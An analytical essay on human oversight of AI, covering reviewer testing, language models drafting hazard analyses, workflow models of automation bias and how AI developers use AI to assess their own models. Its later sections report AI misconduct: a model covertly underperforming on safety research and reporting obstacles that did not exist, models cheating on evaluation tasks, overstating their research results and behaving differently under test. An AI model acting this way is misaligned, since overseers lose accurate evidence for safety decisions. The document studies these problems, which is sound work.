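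An organisation could claim to provide all of this without catching any more errors. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2025) therefore propose treating oversight as a detection task. Testers would measure how well a reviewer distinguishes wrong outputs from right ones and, separately, how readily she rejects outputs in general. They can calculate both from the share of wrong outputs and the share of right outputs that she overrides.

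Such tests take a lot of resources. If a reviewer catches 14 of 20 planted errors, her true detection rate could plausibly be from 46% to 88%. Estimating a rate of about 70% to within five percentage points takes more than 300 planted errors, and a software update may require repeating the test. In a paper on testing compliance with the AI Act, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) acknowledge that checklists take few resources but may miss ineffective oversight, while realistic experiments take many and their results may not apply elsewhere.

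The replies to Green show that oversight can work and that organisations can measure it, but not that the law requires them to measure it. An employer could give a reviewer training, authority and a warning about automation bias without finding out whether she catches mistakes. Technical standards under the AI Act could require such a test before the first high-risk duties apply in December 2027.

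## Which working arrangements protect independent judgement?

Testers who plant errors in a tool's output can measure how many a reviewer catches, but they learn less about whether she would notice something the tool left out. Omissions matter a great deal in hazard analysis, a systematic search for the ways a system could cause harm, because engineers designing a car, an aircraft or a medical device can't design a safeguard against a hazard they haven't thought of. Language models can now draft such an analysis in minutes. How much of the engineer's own judgement goes into the final version may depend on when she sees the draft, how much time she has and what her employer checks.

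### What language models achieve at hazard analysis

Carmakers analyse hazards under the ISO 26262 standard. Engineers describe how a malfunction could lead to an accident in a particular driving situation. They then rate how badly people could be hurt, how often the situation arises, and how easily the driver or others could avoid the harm. A fixed table converts these three ratings into a safety level from A to D, where D is the strictest, or into "QM", which means ordinary quality management is enough.

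*SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine language models on 1,000 cases from real industrial projects, all involving a car that produces drive force when it should not. Certified engineers supplied the reference answers. The models usually identified the right people at risk, but none scored above 0.20, on a scale from 0 to 1, for how well the accident it described matched the engineers' version. They often left out details such as a bend, a slippery road or poor visibility, which affect how likely a crash is and whether anyone can prevent it.

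The models were also weak at assigning safety levels. The best macro-F1 score, which counts rare levels as heavily as common ones, was 0.261 out of 1. A handful of simple rules, such as giving any accident involving a pedestrian or cyclist the top severity rating, scored 0.171 and did better than 5 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt. When Wu and colleagues prompted the models to write out their reasoning before answering, the share of level A to C hazards wrongly rated as QM rose from 14.9% to 41.0%. An engineer who accepted those ratings would have left out safety requirements that the car needed.

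Other mistakes overstated the risk. In one case, a pedestrian or cyclist was crossing 33 metres ahead of a car that was already slowing down. The engineers thought the driver could easily avoid a collision and assigned level B, while a model rated the collision as very hard to avoid and assigned level D.

The benchmark covers only one malfunction, and newer models may do better. But researchers have found similar weaknesses with other methods. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) cites a 2025 study that tested four leading models on HAZOP, a method that examines an industrial process for deviations such as excess pressure. Only 19–37% of the scenarios the models produced were valid. Another 2025 study found models adequate at thinking up hazards but weak at risk assessments that depend on numbers.

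Some developers use a model only to suggest ideas. *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (2026) describes HaGen, a program that generates scenarios for possible aviation accidents from incident reports in a NASA database. HaGen does not predict how likely the scenarios are, and an analyst decides which ones to pursue. HaGen's developers present it as a complement to the analysis that certification requires.

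### The hazard that is not on the list

Suppose an engineer reviews an AI's draft analysis for a robot that will help elderly people at home, an example that Siddique also uses. The draft lists collisions, motor failures and overheating batteries. She checks each entry and finds it sound, but the draft omits the case of a resident with dementia who does not understand the robot's warning signal and stays in its way. Checking the entries cannot reveal this gap, and each correct entry gives her more reason to trust the list.

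An engineer reviewing a hazard list can see and dispute a wrong entry, but to notice a missing one she has to think of it herself, because she has no complete list to compare with. Competent engineers also divide up the same system in different ways, so a list that differs from her own is not necessarily worse. People may discover the omission only after an accident, years later.

Siddique argues that reading an AI's list of hazards makes an analyst less likely to think of one the list has missed, an effect he calls the competence shadow. The list shapes her view of which kinds of hazard are relevant, checking it takes time she could spend searching, and she may doubt a hazard that the AI did not find. Managers who have seen how fast the AI works may also give her less time.

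Software can make some gaps in a safety analysis visible. Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, built a tool for STPA, a method that looks for unsafe interactions between parts that each work as designed. For every action a person or device can take to control the system, the tool creates four empty slots, one for each way the action could be unsafe, such as happening too late. The tool's language model must fill each slot or explain why it does not apply. However, the model also writes the list of people and devices, so the tool creates no slots for anyone the model omits, such as a resident's daughter who can restart the robot by phone.

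### Four ways to divide the work

Siddique compares four working arrangements with a mathematical model. He defines the quality of an analysis, Q, as the share of all safety-critical problems that it contains. In the AI-first arrangement, the AI writes an analysis and a person reviews it. The symbols and assumed values are:

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| q_h | Share of problems a person finds working alone | 0.85 |
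| q_AI | Share of problems the AI finds working alone | 0.65 |
| α | Share of problems the reviewer can still think of after the AI's list has framed the task | 0.8 |
| β | Share of her effort left for searching instead of checking | 0.3 |
| η | Share of her own findings she keeps when the AI did not list them | 0.7 |
| γ | Share of the usual time she gets | 0.6 |

The AI finds any given problem with probability q_AI, and Siddique assumes that the reviewer keeps everything it got right. With probability 1 − q_AI, the AI misses the problem and the reviewer has to find it. Working alone with enough time, she would succeed with probability q_h. Each of the four effects reduces that chance in proportion, so it becomes α × β × η × γ × q_h. Adding the two routes gives:

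Q = q_AI + (1 − q_AI) × α × β × η × γ × q_h

The four effects multiply to 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.1008. The reviewer's chance of finding a problem that the AI missed therefore falls from 85% to about 9%, and the result is:

Q = 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.1008 × 0.85 = 0.68

On these assumptions, the engineer would have found 85% of the problems alone but ends up with 68% after getting help. The other three arrangements do better:

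| Arrangement | How it works | Formula for Q | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Three people and the AI work separately, and a lead analyst merges their findings | 1 − ρs − (1 − ρ)(1 − q_h)^k (1 − q_AI) | 0.88 |
| Clerical | People do the analysis, and the AI handles formatting and cross-references | q_h (1 − εδ) | 0.84 |
| Human first | A person writes an analysis, and the AI then looks for gaps | q_h + (1 − q_h) × a × (1 − r) × q_AI | 0.90 |

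In the independent arrangement, k is the number of people, s is the chance that everyone shares a blind spot (0.4), and ρ is how strongly their failures are linked (0.3). In the clerical arrangement, ε is the chance that a supposedly clerical task involves safety judgement (0.03), and δ is the share of problems this affects (0.5). In the human-first arrangement, the AI acts as a challenger, much like the critiquing expert systems of the 1980s. Here, a is the share of the AI's valid suggestions that the person accepts (0.7), and r is how far the person's list narrows the AI's search (0.3).

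### Does the model hold up?

Nobody has measured these values in safety engineering. Siddique acknowledges this and calls for studies to measure them, but argues that his qualitative conclusions hold across a wide range of values. Some of those conclusions depend on how he makes the comparison.

His formula shows how good the AI must be for AI-first work to match the unaided engineer. Setting Q equal to q_h and writing c for the product of the four effects gives:

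q_AI = q_h (1 − c) / (1 − c × q_h) = 0.85 × 0.8992 / 0.9143 = 0.84

The paper gives this threshold as 0.74, but at that value the formula yields a quality of only 0.76. The misprint therefore makes AI-first work look safer than it is under the paper's own model.

The comparison between the AI-first and independent arrangements is also uneven, because the first has one reviewer and the second has three people. AI-first work reaches about 0.73 with three reviewers, and the independent arrangement gets about 0.84 with one person, just under the unaided 0.85. The 0.84 cannot be right, because merging the AI's list with the person's own cannot remove anything she found. The formula subtracts shared blind spots from the total, although q_h already allows for everything she misses. With three people and no AI, the formula still gives 0.88, so the extra people account for nearly all of the independent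 arrangement's advantage.

The human-first result of 0.90 assumes that the engineer has the usual time for her initial analysis. Siddique writes that managers may shorten this analysis in the human-first arrangement too, but leaves that possibility out of the formula. If the engineer gets 60% of the usual time, as in the AI-first case, the result falls to about 0.67, slightly worse than AI-first. Cutting her time by more than about 8% makes the result worse than she would have achieved alone with full time.

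The most important unknown is how much reading the AI's list reduces a reviewer's ability to find the problems it missed. If an engineer finds 85% of problems alone and the AI finds 65%, AI-first work finds as many as she would alone when she keeps about 67% of that ability. Siddique's values leave her 10%. The British breast-screening readers caught 39% of the cancers their AI had missed when they used it, compared with 71% without it, so they kept about 55%. At 55%, the formula gives 81% of problems found, a loss of 4 percentage points instead of 17. The study was small and covered mammograms rather than hazard analyses, but it did measure the effect.

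Multiplying the four effects may exaggerate the harm. An engineer with 30% of her time left for searching would probably find more than 30% of the hazards she could have found with all of it, because the easier ones come to mind first. But the assumption that reviewers keep all of the AI's correct findings is too optimistic. In the kidney-disease trial, doctors who first answered wrongly and then saw a correct answer from GPT-5 ended with the right diagnosis less than half the time. The quality measure also leaves out invented hazards and wrong severity ratings.

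Siddique concludes that a tool's effect depends entirely on how people use it. He cites a field experiment with 758 consultants, in which AI reduced performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond its abilities. This is good evidence that AI can worsen skilled people's work, but the difference came from the type of task, so the experiment is weak evidence about which working arrangement is best.

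### Does it help to answer first?

*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) tested more directly whether the order of judgement matters. The study gave 70 American doctors written cases and a customised version of GPT-4. One group could use the AI from the start. The other recorded its own answers first, then saw the AI's analysis and a comparison of the two.

The AI-first doctors scored 85% and the answer-first doctors 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the AI-first group did 8.9% better. The AI-first doctors took an average of 631 seconds per case and the answer-first doctors 688, which could also be due to chance. Among doctors who followed the instructions in every case, answering first took 92 seconds longer than starting with the AI.

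These results are compatible with Siddique's model, which favours AI-first work when the AI is much better than the person, as it was in this trial. They suggest that an independent first judgement will not always improve the final decision, and that an organisation with a very accurate tool may lose accuracy as well as time by requiring one.

Answering first does provide evidence of how a tool changes people's judgements. Everett and colleagues found that the answer-first doctors' scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they consulted the AI and fell in 12. They could not make the same comparison for the AI-first doctors, who had left no earlier answers. A record of officers' own ratings before they saw VioGén's would have settled much of the dispute over its 95% agreement rate, because it would have shown how often they had already reached the same rating.

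*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that when a person's first answer matches the AI's, researchers cannot count the result as reliance on the AI. An organisation should therefore count how often experts switched to the AI's answer when the two differed, and how often they were right to switch.

The order can also affect the AI's answers. Everett and colleagues had instructed the AI to analyse each case before considering the doctor's answers, but it often repeated them. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's suggestions included all three of a doctor's diagnoses in 48% of the cases where it had seen the doctor's answers, compared with 3% where it had not. An engineer who asks a language model to find gaps in her hazard list may likewise get her own ideas back. She can avoid this by giving the model only the system description and comparing its list with hers afterwards.

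In 2022 Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues tested whether 19 veterinary radiologists responded differently to an AI's advice if they had to give a provisional answer before seeing it. Those who answered first agreed with the AI less, whether it was right or wrong, and took no longer to finish the task. Committing to an answer first seems to make people more independent of the AI but no better at recognising its mistakes.

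People's confidence in their own answer may affect whether they keep it when an AI disagrees. In an experiment from *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), 27 participants rated their confidence in their answer before seeing the AI's. When the AI disagreed, the least confident participants adopted its answer 81.8% of the time and the most confident 35.9%. The link remained after the researchers adjusted for whether the person and the AI were right, so an expert who is confident but wrong may gain little from a correct tool.

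In hazard analysis, an independent first list can also help estimate how many hazards have been missed. Suppose an engineer finds 40 hazards, a tool working separately finds 30, and 20 are on both lists. She found 20 of the tool's 30, which suggests that she finds about two-thirds of all hazards, so there may be about 60. Together the lists contain 50, which leaves about 10 that neither found. Ecologists estimate animal populations in much the same way. The estimate will be too low if both tend to find the same obvious hazards, but it still indicates that the search is unfinished. If she had read the tool's list first, the overlap would not show what share of hazards she finds on her own.

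### Prompts and screens

Designers can also make people think before they accept a recommendation. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested three ways of doing this with 199 participants: making people give their own answer first, making them ask for the AI's recommendation, and making them wait for it to appear. These designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than simple explanations did. But participants rated the most effective designs lowest, so staff under pressure may look for ways around them.

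Changing how a tool presents its advice seems to achieve less. In a preregistered experiment, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) varied how finely the advice was broken down and whether it came with written explanations. These changes affected how often participants followed the advice, but not how well they distinguished good advice from bad. Participants overrode the AI in 30.5% of trials, and about two-thirds of those overrides rejected correct advice. A screen that only made people more sceptical would probably have led them to reject more good advice as well as more bad advice.

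Interfaces also affect whether people are willing to keep checking. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors for three months as they reviewed conversations between students and an AI learning assistant. The tutors found the task repetitive and could not see whether their corrections had any effect. A filter that let them choose which conversations to review made the work more stimulating, and a feature for sharing examples gave them a sense of community.

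The tutors remained unsure whether their work mattered. Their doubt was reasonable for most of the term, because the lecturer used their collected feedback to update the assistant only once, and no change to the screen could have fixed that. The study was small and focused on the tutors' experience, so it is unclear whether happier reviewers catch more errors. But reviewers who never hear what happened to their corrections have little reason to look for more errors.

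### How two missile crews used similar tools

An employer's training and rules can matter as much as the software. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares the US Army's Patriot missile system with the Navy's Aegis. Both can track aircraft and missiles, classify them as friendly or hostile, and fire with or without a human command.

Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for the Patriot missile-defence system because crews have very little time to stop a ballistic missile. Critics said the training relied on rote drills instead of practice in judgement. In 2003, Patriot crews were involved in three friendly-fire incidents. In some of them, the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the attack on a target the system had misidentified.

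The Navy tends to favour human decisions. Several qualified sailors work to identify each radar contact, and they can do so manually even when Aegis is in an automatic mode. A 1991 training manual warned them that the equipment for recognising friendly aircraft might be faulty.

Yet the Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, was an Aegis ship. According to Kahn and colleagues, the system had correctly identified a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew reported a descending military one. The ship was fighting Iranian vessels at the time, and the crew was under extreme stress.

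A few accidents can't show which service has the safer approach, especially as the systems face different threats. They do show how little the human's formal role determines the outcome. A Patriot operator in semi-automatic mode could refuse an attack, but his training had given him little practice in deciding when to do so. The Vincennes crew had more control over the identification and got it wrong even though the machine had it right.

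### Time, records and practice

Most of the other measures depend on protected time. Siddique describes managers who cut a safety analysis from 40 hours to 24 because the AI produces a draft so quickly. If the finished document looks as good as before, they have a reason to cut again. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) reports on workshops in which participants had 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. An employer who can't give reviewers enough time to check every output fully should decide which ones to check, instead of leaving each reviewer to skim them all.

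If an employer records the origin of each entry in a hazard table, an assessor can see how many hazards the engineer added and whether she worked before or after reading the AI draft. The finished table may not show this, because a table based on a week of analysis can look identical to an AI draft with corrected spelling.

The tool that Tetteh and colleagues built logs every call to the language model and records the model version and settings. It will not export a final report with unresolved errors unless the engineer writes a justification, which it keeps. By default, though, the log stores only digital fingerprints of the prompts and responses. An investigator could use it to confirm that a text is genuine, but not to read the original exchange.

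Testers can assess a reviewer by planting errors in a hazard list. False entries test only whether she can check what is there. To find out whether she notices gaps, testers should delete real hazards from the list and count how many she restores. If other engineers look for the same hazards without seeing the list, comparing the results shows how much of their ability to find missing hazards people keep after reading it, a figure missing from Siddique's model. Testers should use practice cases so that a deleted hazard can't end up missing from a real design.

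A reviewer who restores all 30 deleted hazards in a test might still miss as many as one in ten over the long run. Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, cites a rule of thumb that if no failures occur in n independent trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence.

Supervisors should check agreements as well as overrides. Suppose a tool gets 100 of 1,000 cases wrong, and an expert overrides 60 of those errors and 20 correct outputs. Of the 60 errors that remain, 40 are among the 920 cases where she agreed with the tool. A supervisor who reviewed only the 80 overrides would find none of those 40. A random sample of 100 agreements would contain about four of them. Reviewing both also removes an incentive to agree with the tool just to avoid questions.

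A second AI system is a weaker check on agreements than it may seem. Tan cites a study of more than 350 language models whose errors were substantially correlated, even between models from different companies. The drug-impurity guideline reduces this problem by pairing two programs that work differently.

Practice without the tool may matter most for newcomers. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Requirements Engineering* (Broccia, Arora and colleagues, 2026), 34 students looked for defects in the written requirements for two video games, once with ChatGPT and once without. The requirements contained known defects, such as contradictory numbers, some of which the researchers had planted. Students detected defects about 8% less accurately with ChatGPT, although the estimate was uncertain, and saved no significant time.

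Students generally did better in their second session, but those who had started without ChatGPT improved by about 12% on average, compared with 6–7% for those who had started with it. The students used models from 2025. A better model might have helped them more without teaching them more, since a student who gets a good answer immediately has less reason to work out how to find one.

Experienced staff may need practice too. Kahn and colleagues point out that automation has made flying safer but has also given pilots fewer chances to take control in difficult situations, which may weaken the skills they need in an emergency. If engineers occasionally analyse a system without AI, they get practice, and their employer learns how many hazards they find unaided and can tell whether the tool is helping.

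### Qualifying a tool and qualifying a workflow

Safety standards already require evidence that engineering software works. In aviation, the DO-330 standard sets out how to qualify a tool, with stricter requirements where a tool error could have more serious effects. This approach suits software that should always give the same correct output for the same input, but it is less suited to a hazard-drafting tool, because a plausible list that omits a hazard does not count as a malfunction.

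Siddique therefore wants companies to qualify the whole workflow, meaning the tool, the people who use it, the order in which they work and the time they have. He suggests that assessors ask which arrangement produced each part of an analysis, whether the AI is good enough for that arrangement, and how much of the content is AI output that was only lightly edited.

Ringstad, Fernandes and Ludvigsen, who work for the energy company Equinor, identify a weakness in current risk assessments in *Artificial Intelligence and Major Accident Risk* (2025). Assessors tend to test an AI model in isolation and then rely on the person using it as the last barrier against an accident. The oil and gas industry already counts safety-critical human tasks as barriers in their own right, alongside equipment such as shutdown systems, and defines them for each installation. If assessors treated the review of an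 AI model's output this way, they would have to ask whether the reviewer on a given shift, with a given workload, can do what the safety plan expects.

A whole workflow can be qualified without a person checking everything. Tan proposes deciding for each piece of work whether AI should take part and what would justify accepting its output. To try this, he divided the structural analysis of part of an aircraft wing into 17 units of work. An AI wrote the program that generated the wing's geometry, and the program had to pass 23 automatic checks before anyone could use it. Established software calculated the stresses. Some results looked favourable, but there was too little evidence that the calculation had become stable as the engineers refined it, so the decision went to human judgement. Tan also points out that a recorded human approval shows who had authority to accept a result, not that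 the result is correct.

Workflow qualification would cost more than testing a tool once. Researchers have no standard way to measure how an AI's list affects a reviewer, and a company might have to repeat its tests whenever it changes the software, the staff or the schedule. Tool qualification avoids much of that cost because it doesn't cover the staff or the schedule. If the software stayed the same, the tool would still be qualified even after a company halved its engineers' review time.

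## How do AI developers use AI to judge the risks of their own models?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google assess their most capable models for dangers such as helping people make biological weapons, breaking into computer networks and taking over AI research. AI now does part of the work at several stages of these assessments, though people still sign them off. The AI that helps may be the model under assessment, or a closely related one with much of the same training. This differs from using a language model to draft a hazard list for a care robot, where the tool and the machine being assessed are separate.

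### Setting the threshold

An assessment starts from a threshold, an ability that would call for stronger precautions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets one for automated AI research. A model crosses this threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. The company also treats the threshold as crossed if AI progress becomes twice as fast and automated research is plausibly a substantial cause.

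"Twice as fast" means that one year brings as much progress as two years normally would. If better methods and more computing power normally multiply a model's effective scale by 9 in a year, the doubled pace would multiply it by 81 (9 × 9).

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a lower threshold, called High, for a model that helps each researcher as much as a skilled mid-career engineer would. According to passages quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI decided in November 2026 that GPT-6.2 Astra was its first publicly released model to meet this threshold. Google has separate levels for automating AI research and for accelerating it. FutureSearch reports that Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon lists both as not reached.

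People write these thresholds and also have to judge whether a model meets them, because a test alone can't determine whether a model is as useful as a mid-career engineer or what caused progress to speed up.

### Running and grading the tests

Staff choose the tests, but software runs most of them. Finance.ua's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI ran a simulation based on more than 54,000 coding tasks before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. At ten minutes per task, one person would need about five working years to review them all. In the simulation, Astra set off about half as many warnings of serious misbehaviour as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

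Developers use AI to evaluate their models. In Petri, a testing program that Anthropic released in 2025, one model plays the user, the model under test replies, and another model scores the conversation. People write the scoring instructions and can check a sample of the results.

Developers may also use a model to help evaluate itself. In its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the technical report released with the model, Anthropic disclosed that staff short of time had used the model to debug the software used to evaluate it and to analyse the results. Anthropic acknowledged that a model with harmful aims could use such access to influence its own evaluation, but did not consider this a significant risk with Opus 4.6.

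The rules for grading a model can affect the result more than the choice of grader. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the length of task Sol could complete half the time, based on how long a human expert would take. Sol often cheated. The estimate was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, over 270 hours if it counted cheating as success, and 71 hours (confidence interval 13 to 11,400 hours) if it excluded those attempts. METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It still judged that Sol could not fully automate AI research, so that judgement must have depended on other evidence.

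Outsiders can't always check the grading from published reports. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Fortune (2026) that the system card for GPT-6 Astra gave barely any details of an internal test of how often the model makes things up, and left out even the number of questions.

A model may also behave differently after a test than it did during it. In an international review of AI safety, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go undetected. Better grading does not solve this, because the grader can assess only what the model did in the test.

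### When the tests run out

Tests become less useful once a model passes nearly all of them. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) determined that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold then in force for AI research, but wrote that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the decision rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff.

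METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. It thought the survey was weak evidence because it was small and its questions were too coarse and poorly framed. METR's earlier research had also shown that people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers to such questions.

Anthropic surveyed staff again for its next major model, Claude Mythos Preview. The survey covered 18 people, according to hugobowne's summary in *Autonomy Threat Models*. The model beat the best human results on every automated research task in the company's test suite, so the suite could no longer distinguish a very good model from one that could replace researchers. Anthropic again decided that the model was below the threshold, but it was less confident than it had been about any earlier model.

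For Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic supported its decision with examples of where the model fell short of human researchers, including fabrication and ignored corrections. This is decent evidence that the model could not replace the whole research staff. It is much weaker evidence about whether the model was speeding up their work, since a model that sometimes invents results can still save a careful researcher a lot of time.

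Developers can reasonably ask their staff about a model, since staff use the models all day and may notice weaknesses that tests miss. But staff work for the company that wants to release the model, and few can compare their output with what it would have been without AI.

In November 2026, METR published an 11-week study of Anthropic's internal data that made clearer how far staff impressions can mislead. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that in informal polls, staff estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR considered these answers very weak evidence. It estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

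METR estimated that progress on Anthropic's own index of test scores was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval includes the threshold of 2, so it is unclear whether the pace has doubled. Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7 shortly before, and METR's was higher because it included unreleased models. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, but considered that figure very uncertain too.

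Informed people disagree about this evidence. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that in August Anthropic did not yet believe AI had doubled the speed of its research. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reported that METR later concluded the public version of the August risk report understated the acceleration at the time. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thinks the threshold has already been crossed.

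Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that he agreed with many of METR's conclusions, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he also defended the company's redaction of much of the evidence, saying it was commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. He promised a separate report on where Anthropic stands against its policy. The redactions may be justified, but they leave outsiders with little basis for choosing between Cotra's reading and the company's.

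### Writing the report and signing it

Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. Under its policy, the company's subject experts assess the risks and draft the report, and colleagues look for gaps. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or release can go ahead. They send their decision to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders that appoints some of the directors.

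The board and the trust must give their own approval only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose. OpenAI's 2025 framework is similar in structure, with an internal Safety Advisory Group that reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, company leadership that decides, and a board committee that oversees the process. Google's framework leaves approval to internal governance bodies.

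So there are people who must explain the judgement and others who can question them, as Bovens's definition of accountability requires. But there is a limit to how much the people who sign can know. Anthropic's August 2026 report was 186 pages long, and the company's chief executive depends on experts to explain the evidence to him. The experts, in turn, rely partly on the output of AI systems. The Columbia investigation found that engineers' doubts received less attention each time somebody summarised the analysis for the next level of management. Using a model to summarise test results adds another level at which this can happen.

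A signed verdict can also be wrong for reasons unrelated to AI analysis. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that in the August document, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its safeguards and downgraded the verdict it had given itself in February. Regular reports at least gave the company an occasion to correct the record in public.

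In its policy, Anthropic anticipates that AI systems might do much of the research behind a risk assessment and might be able to manipulate the evidence, and it recommends "very high evidentiary standards" in that situation. This recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow it on its own. It applies to models that have crossed the threshold for automated research, so whether Cotra is right about the threshold has practical consequences. If a model crosses it, Anthropic does commit to an outside review of the risk report.

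### When the tool is related to the model

The more serious a failure would be in an aircraft or other critical system, the more independent the checking has to be from the development. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) compared this practice with AI safety frameworks and found that the frameworks relied on weak assurance methods and on adjusting the model itself, which they likened to a fox guarding a henhouse. Their comparison predates the current frameworks, but the use of AI graders makes independence a more pressing concern.

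Unlike the two drug-impurity programs, a model and a grader from the same company may have learned from much of the same data, so an argument that misled one may also mislead the other. Such failures are hard to see in the usual statistics. In this invented example, a company runs 10,000 test conversations, of which 100 contain dangerous behaviour:

| | Unrelated grader | Related grader |
|---|---|---|
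| Dangerous conversations caught | 90 | 50 |
| Dangerous conversations missed | 10 | 50 |
| False alarms | 50 | 50 |
| Agreement with a perfect human grader | 99.4% | 99.0% |

The related grader misses five times as many dangerous conversations, yet its agreement rate is almost the same because nearly all the conversations are harmless. Checking a random sample of 500 would not help much, since only about five would be dangerous. Planting conversations known to be dangerous would reveal more. Real graders may differ less than these two, and even models from different companies tend to share some errors.

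The tool may also put less effort into some assessments than others. OpenAI reported evidence of this in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026). When staff used GPT-6 Astra for safety research, they noticed it abandoning working solutions and reporting obstacles that did not exist. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为* describes one project, an evaluation of whether models commit sabotage, that made no progress for days until the researcher switched to another model.

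OpenAI gave Astra pairs of coding tasks that had the same technical content but different names, comments and documentation, so that one version looked like safety research and the other like research to make models more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety version and about 16% in the other. GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

People disagree about how alarming Astra's underperformance on safety research tasks is. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was trying to hold back safety research as part of a plan. The underperformance almost disappeared when OpenAI excluded every attempt in which Astra had expressed even a brief ethical doubt, and it grew by half when the instructions included a warning to be careful. Marcus Williams of OpenAI thinks the simplest explanation is that the model finds such tasks suspicious but does not want to refuse openly. The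 AI safety researcher Neel Nanda objected that a well-behaved model would tell the user it did not want to help. thezvi quotes both in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*.

If assessors ask a model to look for weaknesses in another model and it does less work without reporting it, they will see fewer weaknesses and may conclude that fewer exist. This omission error, like a hazard missing from a draft list, does much the same damage to a risk assessment whatever its cause. The result for Sol is more reassuring because it shows that a closely related model does not always share the fault. Giving the same task to two models may therefore expose a problem that neither reports.

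The research group Epoch AI found that models also did poorly when asked to do research on their own. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of computing time to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. Sol's method achieved at most 15% of the human method's gain after an adjustment for its slower training, and Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

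Fable 5 and Sol both presented their results as better than they were. They repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from the luckiest ones. If a useless method's score varies by chance with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 points above the method's true level. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing and Sol's left them out, so the researchers had to check every result themselves.

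This experiment tested research on capabilities, where overstating what a model can do would make it look more dangerous. Overstating how well a safeguard works would make the model look safer, so an assessor can't correct for overstatement by always being a little more cautious.

Adding more AI reviewers helps only if someone uses their feedback well. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* describes agents that wrote two research papers and sent the drafts to several AI review tools. The tools found many of the problems later raised by human experts, who rejected both papers. But the agents largely failed to fix these problems, gave too much weight to the most lenient tool and cited its verdict in their final reports.

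### Why developers use AI anyway

Without AI, a company would have to run far fewer tests or wait much longer for the results. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about ten weeks after GPT-6 Astra. In that time, a small team could not read tens of thousands of records and also design tests, investigate surprises and write the report. A company can choose to wait longer. OpenAI paused some model development in August 2026, partly to make sure it could monitor its models (Bensinger, 2026, *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet*). Even with more time, it would not make sense for people to read every record when nearly all of them are harmless.

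AI can also find things that people would miss. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it had AI review the model's written reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), this review detected many cases of cheating and helped establish that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. METR also asked OpenAI for assurances about the model, so it did not depend on the AI review alone.

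A more surprising argument for using AI is its skill at forecasting. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026), Ben Wilson compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems on questions from May to August 2026. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, down from 20 points in spring 2025. If AI can forecast world events about as well as professionals, developers might reasonably ask it how likely a model is to cause harm.

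### Estimating probabilities

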